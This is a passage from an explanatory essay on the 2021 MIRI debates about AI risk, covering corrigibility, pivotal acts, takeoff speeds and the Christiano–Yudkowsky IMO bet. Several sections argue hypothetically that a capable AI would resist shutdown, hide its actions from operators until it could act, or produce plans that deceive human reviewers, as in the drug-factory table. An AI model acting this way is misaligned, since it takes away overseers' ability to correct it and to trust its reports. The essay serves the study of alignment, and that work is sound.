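where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Nothing in this requires a mind. Yudkowsky told people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs always result in more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a strong enough search will find it however the search works inside. Real creatures only approximate this. Much of a cat's brain may not be searching for anything when it hunts, but past successes and failures have adjusted many parts of it until together they catch mice.

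Yudkowsky expected training to push AIs closer to the formula, because departures from it are wasteful. Soares's example was a plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges, which loses an orange for nothing. If training removes enough such waste, the system will behave as if it valued outcomes consistently, though this doesn't determine which outcomes it values.

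Yudkowsky left open the possibility of a safe system. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He was predicting what developers would get by default from the first methods that worked, in the short time before somebody else made a fatal mistake. That time pressure makes the fourth step depend heavily on the first. A weak, safe AI counts as a failure only if the world needs one dramatic rescue, and Ngo complained that talking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default".

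### Why a good plan resists correction

Soares was not sure that Ngo had understood the point about plans, so on 12 September he restated it with an analogy. He compared the actions in a plan that works to the photons in a laser, which all move in step. He argued that if you forced a 2021 language model to write a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would fail because its actions would be impossible or would interfere with one another. In a plan that could steer history, all the actions would have to push in the same direction.

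The plan would also have to cope with surprises. Soares compared it to a beam that must refocus and redirect itself to hit a small, distant target through fog and past mirrors. In this analogy, people who try to shut the AI down are adding fog, and people who try to give it a different goal are putting up a mirror. They therefore need a plan that overcomes almost every obstacle but gives way to the ones they create. This readiness to accept correction or shutdown is called corrigibility.

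Yudkowsky wrote "GOOD ANALOGY" underneath. He recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days trying to describe an AI that would let them switch it off without steering them into doing so, and every proposal failed. He added that people outside MIRI sometimes published solutions, but that MIRI had already considered all of them and found they would not work for powerful agents.

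The analogy explains well why competence and correction conflict, since an AI that can get around a power cut has much of what it needs to get around an off switch. It is not evidence of how strong the conflict would be in a system trained for both. It also applies only if the plan has to be a laser. Soares guessed that Ngo would accept most of the reasoning and conclude that people should save the world without lasers.

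### Ngo's replies

On 5 September Ngo proposed a different pivotal act: getting AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans could. He thought an AI might come to understand the world much better than people do while being less agentic, meaning it would have fewer large-scale motives and be worse at pursuing them for long. He argued that humans want power partly because they evolved by competing for it, and that they are unusually general because genes carry so little knowledge that each generation has to relearn nearly everything. AI developers don't have to reproduce either condition. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do some reasoning without being very agentic.

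Yudkowsky answered that alignment research would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than designing molecular machines. Ngo said that this was a crux for him. Yudkowsky thought mathematics was less dangerous. If aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, he thought a shallow system with a huge memory and a lot of search might find the proof safely. He thought science was harder to do safely because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, and designing an experiment already means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had not built or run would be somewhere in between, but he couldn't see how to save the world with one.

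Ngo also suggested constraining how the AI reasons. Developers might train an agent on experiments that last a few hours or days. The agent could excel at those but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky said he would use such limits himself, but he did not trust them. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of words), had handled about 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. A hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, but it would not have surprised Yudkowsky.

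Ngo and Yudkowsky were both interested in a narrower constraint, under which an AI could perhaps design molecular machines without being able to learn engineering in general, just as beavers build dams without that ability. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently become very good at predicting protein shapes and was not dangerous, so Ngo asked what made designing the machines so different. Yudkowsky said this might be a crux for him, because if the two problems were of the same kind, people could perhaps safely design the machines with AlphaFold 3. He thought the problems were different in kind, but listed a narrow nanoengineer among the more plausible "miracles", his word for welcome events that his model did not predict.

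Ngo also suggested giving the AI goals about its conduct or the properties of its plans, and not only about results. He thought "obedience" could be as natural a goal for a mind as making paperclips. If developers rewarded it heavily in training, it might become about as strong as the human survival instinct, which he considered a good start even though people sometimes override that instinct. Yudkowsky replied that rules are a clumsy substitute for goals, because a rulebook that worked as well as a capable person would need an unmanageable number of instructions for particular situations. Tallinn commented that people reasonably prefer others to follow rules, and accept some loss of competence in return, because rule-followers are easier to trust.

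Ngo agreed that rules could not replace the search for results, but asked why a planner could not be non-consequentialist about which plans it put forward. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path to an outcome. That answer is incomplete, since a plan can aim at an outcome and still have to pass a separate test, such as being honest with the people who will carry it out. Yudkowsky's stronger objection, made in his third step, was that training might give the AI a test that only resembled the intended one.

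Finally, Ngo suggested that AI might make international coordination easier. It might help monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. It might also produce demonstrations alarming enough to make leaders slow down. Yudkowsky thought the monitoring was either politically impossible or too weak to work. He also thought that convincing leaders would take superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

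They returned to the subject of governments on 14 September, in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*. Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a given government would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for the 2007 mortgage defaults or for pandemics before 2020. He recalled that the FDA had stopped American hospitals from using their own tests during Covid. Ngo suggested that Covid might also teach that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous cost to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this "absurdly, absurdly optimistic". Ngo said he wasn't predicting a good response and only wanted to show that Yudkowsky was picking the pessimistic interpretations. He then asked what could have led anyone to predict such severe lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted them.

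### A plan the AI will not carry out

On 8 September Ngo described a system that writes a plan for reaching a given goal in a given situation, even an imaginary one. It would have to reason about consequences, but Ngo thought this was different from trying to bring them about. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system made sense and would be somewhat safer. He then asked Ngo to imagine giving it the real world as its situation. Yudkowsky argued that this change alone would make it the dangerous planner, and that a single line of code could connect its plans to something that carried them out.

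To see what each of them gets right, suppose a company asks the system how to open a drug factory within two years. Reviewers will meet every month and can cancel the project. Here are three possible plans, with invented figures.

| Plan | Factory opens on time if people follow the plan | Reviewers approve if they fully understand it | Reviewers approve if they miss the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything to the reviewers | 60% | 80% | 80% |
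| Sign contracts that make cancelling ruinous | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Hide delays from the reviewers | 85% | 5% | 90% |

If the system ranks plans by how likely they are to work, it recommends hiding the delays. It doesn't need the goal of building a factory to do this, and it itself takes no action, since the employees who follow its instructions carry out the deception. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the danger is in the plan, because leaving the execution to humans does not change which plan ranks highest.

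Developers could instead train the system to rank plans by whether reviewers approve of them. Reviewers who understand the plans will choose full reporting, as Ngo would hope, but those who miss the deception will again choose the plan that deceives them. When Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict his objection, Ngo said that training on human feedback might produce plans that get good feedback rather than plans that are good.

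Ngo suggested limiting the damage by asking the AI only for short outlines, and by training it to spend 99% of its effort on the task and no more than 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that the 1% would be lethal if an AI designing molecular machines spent it working out how to kill its operators. He also argued that a short outline was no safer if the AI had to think through many complicated things to find it, and that if it didn't have to, people could have written the outline themselves.

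So a great deal depends on how hard the task is. Experienced managers could probably spot a dishonest plan for a factory, and a modest search might never produce one. But nobody in 2021 could have checked a plan for molecular machines that would melt the world's GPUs. Ngo said he was talking about systems only somewhat beyond human ability, while Yudkowsky thought such systems could not perform a pivotal act. The example supports Yudkowsky's view that separating planning from acting doesn't help much, but it doesn't settle whether people could get all the help they need from plans they can understand.

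### Ngo's own case

Ngo had spent most of the sessions questioning Yudkowsky, so on 25 September he wrote a statement of his own views. He began by noting that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding without anything like the general intelligence people had expected it to need. Ngo thought this would continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky commented that he could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not that one might design molecular machines.

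The first major disagreement was about what GPT-3 had learned. Yudkowsky thought it had memorised a lot of shallow patterns. Ngo thought it was at an early point on a continuous path towards understanding, because a system that memorises more and more patterns from the real world has to start understanding how they fit together. He admitted that he had thought of this only after seeing the GPT models, and that his view had previously been closer to Yudkowsky's. In a later log, they discussed whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky conceded that it was some evidence for a similar view held by "Dario", presumably Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

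They also disagreed about why humans achieved so much more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that a mind can cross a threshold and suddenly become general. Ngo thought there had been too little time for a new kind of thinking to evolve. He attributed the gap to humans' larger brains, small adaptations that make them attend to and copy others, and the rich culture they grow up in. He argued that chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence but never had much reason to apply it to technology. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so he did not expect them to make a similar leap later.

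Ngo saw a consequence for safety, claiming that if an AI had learned only to answer questions, and did so as well as a human, getting it to act effectively in the world would be more like teaching science to a chimpanzee than like teaching an adult human a new subject. The researcher Beth Barnes found this unconvincing because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than chimpanzee life and science.

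Shulman raised another difficulty for Ngo by suggesting that culture might not be the only source of sudden gains, because small improvements in reliability can compound over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a task takes a hundred steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of its attempts. At 99.9%, it will finish about 90%. An AI could therefore go from unreliable to very useful without learning any new kind of thinking.

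Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI. In self-supervised training, a system learns from text, code or video. In task-based reinforcement learning, people reward it for doing limited tasks well. In open-ended reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. Ngo worried mostly about the open-ended kind, but he thought it was a long way off because feedback on long-term goals is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. He expected AIs trained on limited tasks to have changed the situation by then. Yudkowsky answered that making environments harder would be easy compared with making AIs that could master them. He was willing to say that disaster was "years, plural" away.

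The statement also compared the competent effort governments would need to make with past efforts, ranging from the ban on chemical weapons to the Second World War. Ngo called his estimates wild speculation. He thought the United States and China could enforce a ban on highly autonomous AI with about as much effort as the world was putting into climate change, and could keep other countries from leading in AI with about as much as the chemical weapons ban had taken. Yudkowsky said that keeping other countries from leading would take an effort closer to the First World War, since it would mean threatening former allies. Shulman also thought Ngo's comparison greatly understated the difficulty, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all depended on one supply chain, in which a single Dutch company, ASML, made the essential machines. In response, Yudkowsky conceded that a lock on AI chips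 might need only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War, not the Second, though perhaps not for long. Ngo thought governments would probably make about as much effort as they had against Covid. On reflection, he judged that his measures demanded too much to justify a lot of optimism.

### A deep regularity or a loose metaphor?

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a powerful enough consequentialist would be dangerous, but they disagreed about what this implied for the first AIs that could make a difference. Yudkowsky thought consequentialism was a deep regularity from which you could predict how trained systems would behave once they could solve hard enough problems. Ngo thought it might be too loose an abstraction to support such predictions.

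On 14 September Ngo compared consequentialism with recursive self-improvement, an idea Yudkowsky had relied on in 2008. AI had since advanced a long way without it. Yudkowsky replied that he had been right about what self-improvement would do, but had missed that a more boring route, using much more computing power, would come first. Ngo answered that Yudkowsky's forecast had still assumed that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo's point was that the case for extinction also assumes that nothing else will make consequentialism less relevant.

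Ngo then asked for predictions that the theory had made in advance and got right. Yudkowsky offered facts that everybody already knew: people want some things more than others, people look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks the first, and creatures that natural selection trained to run around the savannah went to the Moon. He said it was a mistake to dismiss such evidence for being obvious. Ngo objected that clever people have often overestimated how well a beautiful theory fitted facts they already had, and that testing new predictions is the best protection against this.

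They continued the argument in the comments below the log. Ngo said that asking how expected utility theory, the mathematics behind the formula, is wrong about AI was a bit like asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money does flow, but that might be only an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was treating a tool for reasoning as if it were a theory of gravity. With a tool like calculus, he said, the question is whether the thing being studied is close to what the mathematics describes, not whether the tool can prove itself by discovering a planet. Ngo said he first had to know whether the idea was precise enough to describe anything.

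John Wentworth supplied the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn substance A into B and B back into A. If bacteria use resources efficiently, you should be able to assign a value to each substance so that they suppress any reaction that turns more valuable substances into less valuable ones. A biologist could check this, and an exception that served no hidden purpose would be strong evidence against the theory. Ngo thought collecting more examples like this was one of the most promising ways to resolve the disagreement.

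Ngo's request seems fair to me, given the size of the claim. Yudkowsky was predicting the behaviour of machines nobody had built, and he said he had only two major examples to work from, humans and natural selection. Even a good result with bacteria would be weak evidence about neural networks. But Yudkowsky had a fair complaint too. Ngo did not seem to have asked what Christiano's essay on takeoff had predicted in advance, and Ngo's own explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees was no better tested.

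Soares tried to restate the dispute so that future events could settle it. He said Yudkowsky seemed confident that there would be no long "half-capable" period between shallow systems like GPT-3 and frightening, laser-like ones. Much of Ngo's hope lay in that period, when people could practise aligning useful AIs and might even use them to save the world. Yudkowsky replied that his model allowed for such a period, though he later wrote that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years of AIs dramatically increasing world GDP. He was firmer in doubting that an AI could make two strawberries identical down to the cellular level, and put them on a plate, without the world ending.

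Ngo had not changed his mind much by the end of the session, but he expected his views to shift somewhat after he thought it over. He was surprised by how much the crux of their disagreement seemed to depend on takeoff speed, and suggested that Yudkowsky write a longer reply to Christiano's essay.

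## How did Christiano and Yudkowsky turn a dispute over takeoff into a bet?

Yudkowsky soon took up Ngo's suggestion. On 14 September 2021 he read *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay, and typed his objections into the chat as he went. Christiano joined him that evening, and they argued until after midnight. They continued later in September and in early November, with comments from Shulman, Ajeya Cotra (an AI forecaster at Open Philanthropy), and others.

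### Christiano's test for slow takeoff

Christiano had proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which anyone could check against economic statistics. As of 2021, the world economy normally grew by 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it about every twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than normal growth.

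Suppose growth ran at 15, 20, 25 and 40% in successive years and then reached 100%. Christiano would be right, because output would have grown 2.4-fold in the four years before it doubled in a single year. A jump straight from 5% to 100% would make him wrong.

Christiano gave an economic argument for the gradualist claim that slightly weaker AI will already have transformed the world. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that could merely transform it, since they would have earned six months of absurd profits.

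Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He argued that at some point, people working with AI will make progress twice as fast as before. The next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three months. He saw no reason to expect AI to overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, since an AI that took a year to double them would already have overtaken those researchers.

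### Why Yudkowsky expected no warning in the statistics

Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He was happy to argue that world output would not double in any four-year period before then.

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out protein shapes, while the first AlphaFold was not. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait, because they might catch it, but that two more hours of development might let it hide everything and act.

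Feedback makes such thresholds sharper. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky returned to the example of the first nuclear pile, which produced very little power an hour before it became self-sustaining. Multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are very close, but they lead to completely different outputs.

Yudkowsky also thought regulation would keep AI out of most of the economy. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay came from getting permission to sell it. Laws that already blocked most house-building would also block AI from building houses. He therefore expected the first AI with a large effect on output to be one powerful enough to ignore regulators. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, chips and data centres left plenty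 of room for growth, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

Yudkowsky's last major objection was that the crucial route to AGI might be one that few people were looking at. He thought technology often advanced this way, as it had with the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano's view required that nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial route before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano later agreed that his view depended on the crucial research being in the mainstream, but he expected so much speculative money to pour into AI that any promising alternative would attract heavy investment too.

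On 21 September Cotra helped them narrow this down. Both men agreed that an AI able to take off in two hours would come after one able to take off in two years, but they disagreed about how long after. Christiano imagined the time an AI would need to take off by itself falling smoothly, halving roughly every year. At that rate, getting from two years to two hours would take about thirteen years, so the slower AI would have taken off long before anyone could build the faster one. Yudkowsky expected the time to drop abruptly from "never" to something short once the right pieces were in place. Most of the later argument was about whether history contained any drops like that.

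### Humans, chimpanzees and cheetahs

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a precursor with little impact was again the chimpanzee.

Christiano had anticipated this in the essay. He argued that a process that optimises one quantity tends to improve it gradually, while other quantities can change very quickly as a side effect. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution was selecting for reproduction, not technological ability, so the later sudden gain in the ability to build power stations is weak evidence about AI progress. AI developers will select for usefulness directly, so it should rise more smoothly.

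Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano had found a difference between evolution and AI research, used it to set aside evolution as a counterexample, and gone back to assuming smooth progress. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection can add only a few genes at a time. If so few changes gave humans so many new abilities, then a small change to a mind's design can add abilities in many fields at once, whatever the designer was aiming for.

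They then disagreed about which changes had mattered. Christiano thought the gap between humans and chimpanzees came mostly from brain size, or from changes that normally go along with it. Yudkowsky pointed out that elephants' brains are three to four times as heavy as ours. Cotra and Christiano answered that elephants have relatively few synapses, the connections between neurons. Yudkowsky said that, in that case, elephants and large dinosaurs could have added synapses more easily than our ancestors did, so our ancestors must already have had better algorithms. Christiano was willing to accept that algorithms had improved since the dinosaurs, but asked why the decisive improvement had to come after our line split from the chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require this.

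Cotra later remarked that if growth alone might explain the last step to humans, as Yudkowsky had conceded, he should be more open to AGI arriving through steady work on existing methods. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane could be the first to fly without containing any new materials.

In another analogy, on 4 November, he compared AI investors to someone who breeds animals for speed. The breeder would copy falcons and ignore early humans, because a small amount of general intelligence does not make an animal run faster. Humans overtook cheetahs only when they could build vehicles, and by then they had practically won. Investors might likewise neglect the line of research that leads to AGI until it was too late for anyone to catch up.

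Christiano accepted most of the analogy but thought it left out the important step. He was asking when AI would start to replace the people who design better robots, which could happen well before AI made the best robot. Evolution had no equivalent, since early humans did not help natural selection design cheetahs. I think this was his best answer, because it explains why AI might attract huge investment while still far from dominant. However, it assumes that AI becomes useful for research years before it becomes dangerous.

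### Was AlphaGo a jump?

DeepMind's Go programs provided a more recent test. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Yudkowsky had since treated its success as the kind of leap that gradualists fail to expect. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares had used its successor AlphaZero to illustrate his point about steeper curves, because DeepMind had thoroughly reworked AlphaGo's design.

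Christiano tried to measure DeepMind's leap in Go. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year, a stone being the game's unit of handicap. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs, and the first AlphaGo, about four years later, was four or five stones better, which is close to the trend. But Christiano estimated that the best of its successors was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, that was sixteen years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on an estimate that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of schedule. He had first said about five, and he agreed that ten was "just a lot bigger".

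Christiano still didn't think AGI would bring a sudden jump like the one DeepMind made in Go. Before DeepMind arrived, individuals and small groups had written most Go programs, and a well-funded laboratory can easily outdo them. He expected AGI to come from an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars.

Yudkowsky distrusted explanations that came after the event. He didn't recall AI researchers announcing a year in advance that they aimed to beat the Go champions. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had not disagreed with them at the time. This weakened his claim to have been less surprised than Christiano, but Christiano's trend line still wasn't a forecast.

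Christiano was most annoyed by Yudkowsky's repeated suggestion that events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 had caught people who thought like Christiano "flatfooted". Christiano said that if Yudkowsky wanted to claim that reality had proved him right, he should say in advance what he expected to happen. He offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI and let Yudkowsky choose the subject.

### Why most of the bets failed

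The offer was hard to accept because the two men made similar short-term forecasts. Yudkowsky expected trends to mostly continue until the end, so he too would bet that a steadily rising graph would keep rising. He predicted that AIs would pass through the range of human ability faster and faster, as they had in Go compared with chess. But he expected that if someone plotted those times, Christiano would extend the same line.

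Cotra suggested betting on a set of benchmarks and counting how many broke upwards from their trends. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted they could agree on what counted as a break. He also expected companies to tune their systems to the benchmarks, which would keep the graphs smooth even if something important had changed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a bet about revenue, which should have been easier to measure. Christiano predicted that income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would soon reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two, so he offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted a single figure, with one of them betting above it and the other below. They also worried that competition might hold down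 the income from a very valuable product. Christiano said the main thing he learned from the first evening was that Yudkowsky did not expect a surprise AI to earn much money, even if he thought one could end the world. That ruled out many of the bets Christiano had in mind.

Only one side could win the other proposed bets. Yudkowsky agreed that spending more than $50 billion on training one model would begin to look like Christiano's world, and guessed that spending $10 trillion was perhaps twenty times more likely there than in his own. World economic growth of 10% in a year because of AI would also count for Christiano. But Christiano told Yudkowsky, "You don't get to win until doom", since Yudkowsky could not collect on slower growth while there was still time for it to pick up.

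Christiano and Yudkowsky sometimes disagreed about what an existing result meant. On 3 November Yudkowsky presented EfficientZero, a system that had learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million, though it reached higher scores. If the comparison was fair, Yudkowsky wrote, the result falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. The writer Gwern then estimated the real gain at about fourfold. Christiano thought the field had improved perhaps twofold the year before and fourfold the year before that, so the new result looked ordinary to him. He added that his theory was about fields where many people worked, and hardly anyone was working on this problem. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, and Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won a "Bayes point", a little credit for the better prediction.

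They came closest to a bet on their real disagreement when they discussed how much one clever idea can improve an AI system. Christiano said he would be surprised if, in a crowded field, an innovation improved results more than spending four times as much on computing. If DeepMind beat Google Brain at machine translation the next year with a tenth of the computing, he would count it as significant evidence against his view. While looking for comparisons, he checked the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and found reported computing savings of about tenfold on one translation benchmark and a hundredfold on another. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view, but he kept his prediction because he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew. They never settled which fields were crowded enough to count, or how to compare systems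 when laboratories rarely publish the figures needed.

They also considered betting on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought a proof before the end of the world was 40 to 65% likely, depending on how soon the end came. Neither man could predict much about this problem from his model, and they did not agree on terms.

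### A gold medal by 2025

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement they could bet on, in the comments below the first published log. Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about AI proving theorems, and asked what AI would not be able to do within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six hard problems worth seven points each.

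Christiano at first gave about a 1% chance of success by 2024, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16% by the end of 2025. After looking up past problems and the scores that had earned medals, Christiano raised his estimate to 8% for gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he would normally take to be problem 6, in one of those years. He published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and invited Yudkowsky to name a figure higher than 16% if he wanted more credit for winning. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

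Christiano and Yudkowsky were betting credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. A forecaster earns one bit for assigning the eventual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster did.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| AI does not win gold | 92% | 84% | log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bit to Christiano |

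The payoffs are uneven because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would be only weak evidence about who was right. The bet was still fair by their own estimates of the chance of gold. Christiano, at 8%, could expect to gain about 0.04 bits on average, and Yudkowsky, at 16%, about 0.05.

By this scoring, a gold medal would lead someone who had trusted both men equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought this shift was far too large, since neither man had put much work into the question, and suggested about 5% instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the calculation to a footnote. He was also uneasy that most people in deep learning seemed to side with Yudkowsky and might well give a probability above 16%. He would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

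Christiano said in advance how his views would change if an AI won a gold medal. He might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because the result would suggest that progress depended more on social facts and engineering effort than on steadily scaling up models. He might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would update less in the same direction if an AI won gold only in some years and could not solve the hardest problems, and not at all if it won bronze or silver.

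Christiano also described the bet's limits. He called it mostly a brute test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems. It was a poor test of extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a sudden success would not show that progress jumps in crowded fields. And because theorem proving had little economic value, the bet could not show whether companies would invest heavily in AI before a takeoff. Christiano thought many other questions did bear on these issues, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one they disagreed on.

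Yudkowsky reminded readers in the comments that, before he and Christiano agreed on the bet, he had named several events that would favour Christiano, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year.

### The result and what it was worth

The bet also became a public market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where Christiano posted detailed rules before the 2025 contest. The developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems and finish each day's three problems within the 4.5 hours students get. They could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. Only complete solutions would count.

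Christiano also clarified that he had meant an AI built before the Olympiad in July, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that let developers attempt the 2025 problems until December. The distinction ended up not mattering, because in July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. The prediction market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later resolved to yes. Christiano confirmed the outcome, and Yudkowsky won the bet.

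Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the models' Olympiad results revealed little because the set of problems was unlucky. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest, and an earlier Google system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The models therefore had no chance to show a modest improvement in what they could solve. Epoch AI saw the real gain in reliability, since the models got five proofs right with a single submission for each.

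Epoch's comparison of the medal with what AI could do a few months earlier is a good reason not to treat July 2025 as a sudden leap, but it does little to support Christiano's forecast. The bet was about what he expected in early 2022, and his 8% looks no better if AI was already close to gold by the spring of 2025.

Before the contest, Christiano had attributed his error partly to overestimating the difficulty of problems in an area he knew well, and partly to Yudkowsky naturally picking the subject on which they differed most. He had also changed his estimate within a week without seeing any new AI results, so he doubted that the early figures were good evidence of his ability to forecast AI. But he put part of the error down to fast public progress in AI mathematics, which over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

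Christiano had worried most that a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. Instead, language models wrote proofs in ordinary prose and reached a cutoff of 35. He had also thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Problem 6 in 2025 was such a problem, and no AI found the right answer. Under the terms he set in 2022, a gold medal without the hardest problem called for a smaller update than the full move from 30% to 50%.

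## Were the disagreements about AI or about how to reason?

The Olympiad bet compared two guesses about mathematics, so it could not explain why people who agreed on many facts about AI expected such different futures. By November 2021, some of the debaters suspected that they were also reasoning in different ways.

The researchers argued about this most openly in the last of the MIRI logs, a conversation between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah that began on 6 November. Shah had just drafted a summary of the Ngo debate for his Alignment Newsletter, and Yudkowsky had corrected it by email. MIRI released the log on 28 February 2022. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) then invited readers to question Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah on 2 March, and much of that session was about how to think about the future.

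Shah accepted a part of Yudkowsky's case that Ngo had resisted. He agreed that plans powerful enough to change the world require consequentialist reasoning, and that people would eventually build AIs that produce such plans. But he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He thought imperfect safeguards might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act, and that the AI might have good enough goals without much effort from its developers. He also expected people to coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest uses.

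### The demand for details

Yudkowsky began with the theory that optimists' stories about AGI seem plausible only while they stay abstract. Suppose someone proposes an AGI that "just helps humans". If you ask how powerful it is, they may briefly picture it handing over complete recipes for molecular machines, and say it is very powerful. If you ask how safe it is, they may picture it giving a mathematician a hint, and say it is very safe. They have imagined two different systems, but the description is too vague for anyone to notice. Adding details would reveal the problem, because the instructions for molecular machines would run to megabytes and no human could check what they did.

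Yudkowsky admired the physicist Richard Feynman for asking, in a class about "essential objects", whether a brick was one. Everyone in the room had a different idea of what that would mean. Yudkowsky similarly asked Shah what a safe, narrow AI would actually do to help with alignment research. He predicted that people would think of hints for mathematicians and realise he would call them useless. They would then think of molecular machines, realise he would call those unsafe, and go back to something abstract.

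Shah gave examples instead. An AI assistant could examine a neural network, run experiments on it, and name its parts in terms people understand, or rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that would make another AI misbehave, which developers could use for training or as a safety test. Shah thought an AI could become very good at connecting the insides of networks with human concepts without being very general or consequentialist.

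Yudkowsky had similar ideas on his own list. He guessed that about 5% of such ideas work, so testing sixty might produce three successes. But he thought better tools for looking inside AIs would mostly give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, and no way to stop the systems. Shah pointed out that training on the bad inputs was meant to change the system. Yudkowsky saw this as one more trick with the scoring rules used in training.

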